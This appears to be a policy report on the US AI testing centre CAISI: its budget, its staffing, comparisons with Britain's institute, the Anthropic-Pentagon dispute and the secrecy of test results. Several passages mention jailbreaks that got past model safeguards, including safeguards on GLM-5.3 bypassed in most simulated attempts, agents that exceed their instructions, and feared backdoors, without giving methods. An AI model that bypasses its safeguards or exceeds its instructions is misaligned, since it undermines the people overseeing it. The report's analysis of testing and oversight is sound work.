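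The $15 million includes $5 million from a loan, on top of CAISI's appropriation. CAISI borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, and spread it over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The Institute for Progress notes that the loan predates the centre's 2025 change of name and was for a narrower set of tasks, mainly building evaluation tools and testing models.

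The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September. In November, ABC News still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, so the centre may have lost a third of its funding when the loan ran out.

The largest figure is the administration's request for 2027. The Institute for Progress puts it at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase, while slides from NIST (2026) show an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. The difference is too small to affect what CAISI could do. Some members of Congress have also urged their colleagues to increase NIST's AI funding rather than just maintain it (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

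CAISI's funding was small well before these disputes. In 2025 NIST planned to spend only $10 million of its base laboratory funding on AI. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's whole budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress instead gave NIST $1.85 billion but capped CAISI's share at about 0.5% of that amount.

### How the Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's costs

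The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. To reach these figures, the institute grouped the tasks in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 statement into four areas. It then estimated how many people each area would need, after talking to evaluation organisations and comparing their staffing with that of bodies such as UK AISI.

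The estimate prices each person at about $350,000 a year. This is the top ordinary federal salary in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. The multiplier comes from NIST's own budget. For the fully equipped centre, the four areas cost:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to follow developments in AI and run evaluations
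- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry

These add up to $52 million, enough for nearly 150 people. The institute then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for overheads. It then adds 10% of the resulting total for contractors and 8% for computing. Applying these steps to the $52 million gives between $74 million and $79 million, so the institute's full model must include other costs.

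The same method gives a rough estimate of how many people each budget could support. Each employee costs about $454,000, including overheads, contractors and computing.

| Annual budget | What it represents | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's maximum for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the two-year loan | 33 |
| $26 million | Estimate for a limited centre | 57 |
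| $27–28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59–62 |
| $84 million | Estimate for an equipped centre | 185 |

A limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and do basic research on how other countries use AI. It would have little time to work with intelligence agencies and could not help industry plan for AI incidents.

The Institute for Progress wants the government to build more capacity, so it has a reason to estimate high, but some of its assumptions lower the figure. It expects other agencies to share the work of building biological and chemical tests, and it assigns few people to testing general abilities because companies already do that well.

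An equipped centre could cost more than $84 million, because two of the institute's assumptions look optimistic. The institute expects a finished test to last for many years, which would let CAISI later move the people who built it to other work. CAISI may instead have to keep replacing its tests, since GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench soon after the two institutes had used that test on Kimi K3. Computing could also exceed its assumed 8% share of the cost, because long tests such as UK AISI's simulated attacks use a lot of it.

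The institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison is a weak argument for more funding, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### How many people CAISI has

CAISI seems to have had no more than about 33 staff in the summer of 2026, though its losses are harder to estimate. Transformer reported that summer that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the Star put the British total at roughly 100. By the Institute for Progress's cost estimates, $15 million would also support about 33 people, so CAISI seems to be about as large as its budget allows.

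ABC News reported that CAISI had "experienced departures" but did not say how many. Without that number and a reliable headcount from before 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has shrunk or just failed to grow. In December 2025 NIST tried to recruit AI experts to work with CAISI as federal employees, as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations.

Some of its best-known specialists also stayed. According to Transformer, many people regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended and was still CAISI's head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. This is evidence against a wholesale loss of expertise. But the centre is vulnerable to departures, because an office of about 30 people would struggle to replace someone like Christiano.

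### The response to Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview tested whether the government could use what its testers knew. A month earlier, NIST (2026) had told its advisers that CAISI was already testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and checking how well AI agents resisted new kinds of attack. A model with strong hacking skills should not have surprised CAISI.

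The rest of the government was less prepared. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. The institute argues that the government had more than a year's warning.

The White House also had to repair relations with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Boak and O'Brien reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. The White House called the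 meeting "productive and constructive".

Weeks after the launch, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access to Mythos. CISA warns hospitals, utilities and other vulnerable essential services of threats and helps them defend their computers, so it had an obvious use for a model that could find unknown flaws in their software. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

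CISA had also shrunk by nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The administration's 2027 budget would cut its funding by a further $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). The White House budget office defended the cut by accusing CISA of focusing on censorship instead of protecting critical systems. Access to Mythos would have been less useful to an agency with too few people to act on what the model found.

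More testers at CAISI would not have solved this problem, because someone still had to decide which agencies needed Mythos, get Anthropic to agree, and make sure those agencies had the staff to use it. A larger CAISI might have planned this, since coordinating other agencies is part of its job, but it could not have reversed the cuts at CISA.

Biden's reporting requirement might have given officials months to prepare for Mythos. If the model exceeded the order's computing threshold, they would have learned of Anthropic's training plans. Losing this notice is the most specific way deregulation could have left the government less ready. But CAISI's existing agreement with Anthropic covered testing before release and could have given a similar warning. A report to the Commerce Department also would not have given CISA access to the model.

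### How Britain's institute kept its staff and money

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. His Conservative government set up the institute that November. Keir Starmer kept the institute when he became prime minister after Labour won the July 2024 general election. His government renamed it and narrowed its remit in February 2025, a few months before Lutnick did the same to the American institute.

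After both changes, the British institute still had far more people and money than CAISI. The Star reported that the British government had backed it with £360 million, or about $480 million. That sum must cover several years, because other reports imply annual spending of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News put it at about eight times. The figures differ because Transformer counted CAISI's loan and ABC News did not.

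UK AISI has roughly three times the staff and six times the money of its US counterpart, so it can spend about twice as much per employee. Its advantage therefore probably comes partly from computing and outside research, as well as from its larger team.

Higher salaries don't explain Britain's recruiting success. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

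UK AISI can offer such people more colleagues and some chance that ministers will listen to them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

Britain has also handled ties to AI companies differently. Ian Hogarth, the institute's co-founder and current chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Burns had also given up Anthropic stock, but the White House apparently still considered his time there disqualifying. Researchers choosing between company and government jobs would probably find the British approach more reassuring.

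UK AISI also had an interim director in 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took the post in September 2025. The institute continued to publish and find weaknesses in leading models, so the lack of a permanent director can't by itself explain CAISI's difficulties. Money and political support probably matter more, as does having an interim director who isn't also running a large scientific agency.

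### Thin funding

Limited funding is the best-supported explanation for CAISI's small size. Its staffing closely matches what $15 million can support, and the gap with Britain is even wider in funding than in staff. Congress set the low funding cap, but the administration could have done more within the existing budget.

According to the Institute for Progress, NIST has about $1.1 billion for the core work of its laboratories and can move roughly 70% of it between projects. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. This would leave less for other laboratories, which may be why NIST has not done it. The Commerce Department has other options, including a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year.

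Deregulation did not require any of these decisions. The administration could have requested its 2027 increase a year earlier without changing its policy on rules for developers.

### White House rivalries

Rivalries explain CAISI's lack of influence better than its lack of staff does. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, after the dispute over Anthropic's models in June. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour but regained influence by signing the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic.

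Lutnick had designated CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing frontier AI. But when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it contacted Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon evidently did not think CAISI could act on an urgent warning.

The White House was also losing advisers who understood the technology. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, also planned to leave, a departure Axios said would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. A testing office has more trouble being heard when fewer officials can tell its serious findings from its minor ones.

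CAISI had a limited role in the June dispute. Fall held technical meetings in Washington and, according to Transformer, officials briefed him on the models' capabilities. After the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in publicising this. If its account is accurate, CAISI's work may have helped persuade officials to end the ban, though it may have had little influence on the decision to impose it.

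An administration that favoured strict regulation could have similar quarrels, perhaps worse ones, because its officials would have more power to fight over. Critics may also have cause and effect reversed, since The Information attributed the failure of Trump's original plans for light regulation partly to staff turnover and turf battles.

### Hostility to Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic is the most likely reason for Burns's removal, and it may have delayed some agencies' access to Mythos. The dispute was about the military's use of AI and did not result from repealing rules for developers. The Pentagon used government power aggressively against Anthropic, which is hard to describe as deregulation.

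The hostility was also uneven. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos despite Hegseth's designation. Bessent's concerns about the model's effect on banks helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Officials were evidently willing to cooperate with the company when they needed its technology, so the dispute alone is unlikely to explain why CISA lacked access for weeks.

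Its effect on recruitment could last longer and extend to candidates from OpenAI or Google, since any developer might fall out with a future administration.

### How much deregulation contributed

The claim that testing capacity depends on regulation is too strong. Britain's institute has done well without legal duties to support it, and it has survived a change of governing party and a narrower remit.

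Britain never had an equivalent of Biden's reporting requirement, so comparing the two countries can't show what happens when a government repeals such a duty. Britain's institute also didn't face a drive to shrink the civil service, as the American institute did in 2025, or a public feud between ministers and a leading developer. It might have lost testers too under those conditions. A comparison of only two countries can't separate the effects of these differences.

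Comparing the two institutes also understates total American capacity, because CAISI can draw on the nuclear weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency, whose staff and budgets don't appear in its figures. UK AISI works with British intelligence agencies, but it has a more central role in its government's testing. The United States may therefore have much more expertise than CAISI's staff of about 30 suggests, although that expertise is less useful if the agencies don't work together.

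Deregulation may still have contributed indirectly. The belief that AI safety was a pretext for regulation helped persuade the administration to revoke Biden's order, and it probably also made officials suspicious of the institute and its staff. In that case, the repeal and the institute's troubles had a common cause, rather than one causing the other. Kelly left within weeks of the revocation, and some of her colleagues may have concluded that the new administration did not value their work. Dismissal threats and the offer of paid leave came at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which of these pressures mattered most.

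The 2027 budget will be a better test if Congress grants the request, because CAISI would have enough money to roughly double its staff while developers remain free of new federal duties. If it then hires and keeps good people, low funding was probably the main obstacle. The critics will have a stronger case if qualified candidates still turn it down, but they would need to find out whether the lack of regulation or what happened to Burns put the candidates off.

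## Whether companies share models without a legal duty

More testers would help CAISI only if developers kept giving it models to test. Neither American nor British law requires developers to share their models, so the extent to which deregulation endangers testing depends on why they agree to it.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will share a model when

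B + pF > D + qH

B is what the company gains from testing: flaws found early, goodwill with officials, and less blame if something goes wrong later. The chance of a penalty for refusing is p, and F is its size. The drawbacks of testing are D, the harm from delays and leaks, and H, the damage if officials use a finding against the company, which has probability q.

The figures below are invented, with F and H both set at $20 million.

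| $ million (invented) | Strictly enforced duty | Weakly enforced duty | No duty | No duty, but informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of testing (B) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected penalty for refusing (pF) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Delay and leaks (D) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Findings used against the company (qH) | −4 | −4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Net gain from sharing | +2 | −2 | +0.5 | +1 |

Repealing the strictly enforced duty cuts the developer's gain from sharing from $2 million to $0.5 million. The developer still shares, but a delay that cost it an extra $1 million would now lead it to refuse. Repealing the weakly enforced duty leads the developer to start sharing. It had refused because it feared what a regulator would do with the results more than it feared the penalty. Deregulation lowers both the penalty and this fear, so its net effect on sharing depends on which falls further.

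Under informal pressure, no law requires a company to share its model, but officials can hurt it in other ways if it refuses. To an outsider, the sharing would look voluntary, as it would if there were no pressure. If officials punished companies for what testers found but never for refusing, the developer's net gain from sharing would be −$1 million, so it would not share.

The model also shows why the American repeal of January 2025 is a poor test of the question. Biden's order never required companies to give testers access, so revoking it removed no penalty for refusing, though it did give companies one less reason to fear the government. The behaviour of companies that kept sharing afterwards is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Congress created a duty to give access and later repealed it.

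### Companies that kept sharing, and companies that came late

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the order, and three more companies signed in May 2026. According to NIST, some of the models CAISI had tested by then were still unreleased.

Developers also seek outside testing when no government is involved. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Two fierce competitors would probably not have done this unless they saw some benefit in outside testing. The exchange doesn't show that this benefit outweighs the costs of sharing a model early, because the models were already public, so testing them delayed no launch and revealed no unreleased product.

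OpenAI's request that policymakers give CAISI more money and support is weaker evidence of voluntary cooperation. A company that wanted ineffective testing would probably not have made the request. But OpenAI gave up nothing by asking, and it could benefit because a better-staffed CAISI would finish tests sooner and also examine OpenAI's rivals.

Britain's early experience was less encouraging. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading companies and several governments agreed to work together on testing new models before release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that most major developers had not let UK AISI test their latest models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark,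 a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

Clark's explanation is plausible, because UK AISI was only five months old and neither side had settled how to give access securely or how long a test should take. In the model, this means D was high. Access improved once they had worked some of this out, even though Britain had passed no law requiring it. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

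The threat of a law may have encouraged companies to cooperate, however. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Developers that expected such a law had a reason to show that it was unnecessary. The government then put off its bill, and the companies kept cooperating. If the threat had been their main motive, they should have cooperated less as it faded.

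In the United States, Google and Microsoft promised the White House in July 2023 that they would allow outside security testing, but they did not appear in an announced agreement with CAISI until almost three years later. Google had shared models with Britain in the meantime, so it did not refuse all government testing. Amazon and Meta made the same promise in 2023, but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement named them. CAISI can test Meta's downloadable models without permission, but only after their public release. Voluntary access therefore started with the most willing developers, and a government can't assume that the next developer to reach the frontier will be as willing.

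### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over military use of Claude shows how a conflict between a developer and part of the government affects model sharing. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

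On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same Act to impose the reporting duty.

Anthropic publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

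The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved the kind of candour that safety testing needs, though neither side was arguing about testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had emailed the Pentagon about Claude's limits and how it could fail. The Pentagon's case against the company later included a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. An engineer at another developer might reasonably conclude that frank remarks to officials and contractors can end up in a legal file.

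The government seems to have given little weight to its own tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for use. The Pentagon said it feared hidden biases and backdoors, but it did not explain in its record why these evaluations would miss hidden biases.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts ruled differently partly because the laws differ, as AEI's *Of free speech claims and supply chain risks* noted when the rulings first diverged.

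In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of the claims on 27 August. One of the two laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She pointed out that a Pentagon official had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

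The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk.

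The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the California ruling rejects the wider bans on its use by other agencies and in contractors' unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

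*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin accepted it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the Pentagon from using Claude for its accounting.

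Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the September ruling, CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now make a company a supply chain risk. These groups represent contractors with an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power, but the uncertainty they describe is real. In the model, that uncertainty raises both q, the chance that officials will use information against a company, and the expected penalty for refusing a request.

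### Whether Anthropic's testing work continued

In early March the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, linked the Energy Department's review to the nuclear safeguards that the NNSA and Anthropic had built together. But the orders may have covered projects that used Claude as a tool, rather than tests of what Claude knows about weapons. The court's account does not specify which, and there seems to be no public record of whether the safeguards work resumed after Lin's order in March.

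The classifier described in Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* was already in use and would keep running under a stop-work order. The order would do harm later, if the NNSA stopped telling Anthropic which new questions should concern it.

Cyber testing resumed quickly, if it stopped at all. Several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, but by 14 April CAISI, part of the same department, was testing Mythos Preview's hacking ability, according to a Politico report that Reuters could not confirm. Lin had suspended the ban almost three weeks earlier, and Anthropic could do business with any agency outside the Pentagon while the case continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Politico's description of agencies quietly sidestepping the president,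 which Rajan (2026) relayed in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, therefore overstates their defiance.

Later evidence makes the Politico report more credible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the memo justifying the designation. On 1 May, he said that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). Days later, CAISI confirmed that its partnership with Anthropic was ongoing. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it.

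MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor* reported that Michael still ruled Anthropic out as a Pentagon supplier, though he called Mythos a "national security moment". An official had told Axios in April that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. Trust seems to have survived or recovered between Anthropic and the offices that wanted to understand its models, even though it broke down with the officials who buy for the military.

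The recovery was fragile. An official told Axios that in June the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models but failed to persuade it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the export controls that followed. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) partly blamed clashing personalities for the renewed conflict, which came after a thaw led by the White House.

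This case gives developers little reason to refuse testing. The damaging report apparently came from another company, and Anthropic could not have prevented it by keeping the model from CAISI. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people can look for a jailbreak and tell officials about it. A developer is better off if a government tester finds the flaw first, while there is still time to fix it quietly.

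### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

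Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, "promptly reported" them to the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Anthropic had published its earlier discoveries. In July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company took its more dangerous findings to the government first.

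Anthropic's disclosure is the best public example of a company volunteering bad news about its own models' abilities. No federal law clearly required it. Even Biden's order might not have covered it, since the order's interim list of tests to report included software vulnerabilities, whereas these flaws are in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, when it made the disclosure.

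The example has limits. The companies are keeping their exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported. They reported what their models had found but did not say whether CAISI or anyone else in government had tested the models. They also had strong reasons to report. Both depend on the affected cryptography and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems. A rival might also find the same weakness, in which case staying silent would gain them little and might look terrible later. A company that found a weakness only in its own safeguards would face less pressure to report it.

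According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration also coordinated their public statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Such coordination is useful in an emergency, but it also meant that the public learned of the companies' cooperation from the companies and officials involved.

### Telling goodwill from fear

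Goodwill, broadly defined to include a company's own interest in finding flaws, best explains why companies cooperated with government testers in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI met British testers nearly every week while Britain had no law to punish it for refusing and the Trump administration was promising to leave developers alone. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although Britain could do little to an American company that refused.

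In the summer of 2026, while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. Fear of a ban better explains this decision. According to RANE, OpenAI called the limited launch the best route to a wider release, but a company that feared a ban would also say that.

The agreements of May 2026 fit either explanation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed a month before the export controls, so the controls can't have been the reason. But they signed two months after the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and Google and xAI each had a Pentagon AI deal worth up to $200 million to protect. The alarm over Mythos had also made testing look more valuable to everyone. The December disclosure also fits both explanations, because by then any developer knew that officials could shut down a model if its dangers surprised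 those officials.

Comparing what companies share with Britain and America would help show why they share it. If they mainly want to find flaws, UK AISI should get models as early as CAISI does, and with as few safeguards. If they fear sanctions, CAISI should get better access. Published system cards credit Britain with more findings, which suggests that companies mainly want to find flaws, but CAISI's secrecy makes the comparison uneven. The comparison would also no longer show companies' motives if the secret American framework restricts what they may share abroad.

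Comparing cyber and biology testing could also help show why companies share models, because the June order's threshold covers only hacking ability. A company driven by fear would submit its strongest cyber models on time but be slower to offer a version without safeguards for tests on pathogens, while a company that valued testing for its own sake would treat the two alike. Similarly, if the framework doesn't cover Meta's closed models and Meta submits them anyway, pressure is an unlikely explanation.

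Congress might limit the use of export controls against models, or the full appeals court might rule for Anthropic. Either would reduce the threat to companies. If they then sent models later, or in weaker versions, that would be the most direct evidence that fear had been a major reason for sharing. CAISI could show such a change by publishing, for each model it tests, how many days before release it got access, which version it received, and whether the company had turned down a request. None of this would reveal a test question or a dangerous result.

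## Who should run the tests and who should see the results

CAISI has published little about American models since June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop releasing its assessments. News organisations reported in the autumn that the White House was also bringing some of the centre's senior staff closer to it. Both steps affect who can use the test results and who can influence them, though neither changed AI companies' legal duties.

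### The halt on publication

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The pause came as concern grew that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

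Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, but her statement did not explain the pause. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the news intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

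When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after the halt, the public had little more than Anthropic's word on how serious the jailbreak was. Even a two-page assessment from CAISI could have supported or undermined the company's account.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He also praised the NSA, which has a central role under the June order, and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. The press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), sounds firmer than the letter, in which Budd asks the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible"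 and so leaves the decision with the officials who ordered the halt.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's own AI Action Plan had "explicitly directed" it to do so. The plan is less strict, telling CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and wanted an answer by 1 September. In November, the White House still did not respond to specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

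### What CAISI has published since June

ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. NIST lists five relevant publications since the halt:

- 17 July: an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai
- 23 July: the joint assessment with Britain of Moonshot's Kimi K3
- 17 September: an assessment of the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3
- 16 October: guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA
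- 24 November: the draft guidance on measuring uplift

The first two assessments came out before the White House finished its testing framework, so the pause either exempted Chinese models or ended early for them. CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since late 2024. Such assessments were therefore already rare before the pause, though CAISI may have been about to publish more.

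The reports still use American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released seven months before the report, and its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. According to NIST, GLM-5.2 also seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models.

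Khanna's complaint has some basis. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias, but its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 covered only cyber capabilities. The narrower testing of Kimi K3 may have an ordinary explanation, because UK AISI and CAISI called their work preliminary and said the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

Other organisations have used the published work or added to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so it helps that they could also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October. It found the model more than twice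 as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Anthropic and the Japanese institute could run these tests because anyone can download GLM-5.3, but hardly anyone outside government can repeat CAISI's tests of an unreleased American model. CAISI publishes less about such models than about those others can test themselves. UK AISI partly fills this gap with a comparison of open-weight and closed models, published in July 2026, that used both short hacking tasks and simulated networks.

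### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Published results can guide attackers. If a report describes a jailbreak in enough detail for others to check it, readers can also copy it. If testers report that a model fails at one step in making a pathogen, a terrorist group learns where it needs a human expert. If they report that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, foreign spies learn which company's weights are worth stealing.

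These are good reasons to withhold prompts, jailbreaks and most results on weapons, but weaker reasons to withhold overall scores. They also don't fit what CAISI has published. A criminal would probably benefit most from knowing which model to download and strip of its safeguards for hacking, and CAISI's September report included that information. The score of a closed American model is less useful to a criminal, who would still have to get past the company's filters and account bans.

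Officials could reply that defenders urgently need warnings about downloadable models because nobody can recall the models. That is a fair defence of the reports on Chinese models, but it also shows that the benefits of publishing can outweigh the help to attackers. Commercial confidentiality may better explain the difference in treatment. The government cited it in October when it withheld records about the testing framework, and a Chinese developer has no agreement with CAISI to protect.

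Publication lets outsiders check the testers' work. Kimi K3 gained full control of none of the 41 targets on ExploitBench, and readers can calculate from this that a model with a true success rate of 7% would also get none about one time in 20. The two institutes also disclosed that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability relied on this one benchmark, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. An official who receives only a secret one-line summary may not learn how many targets were tested or that the estimate relied on a single benchmark.

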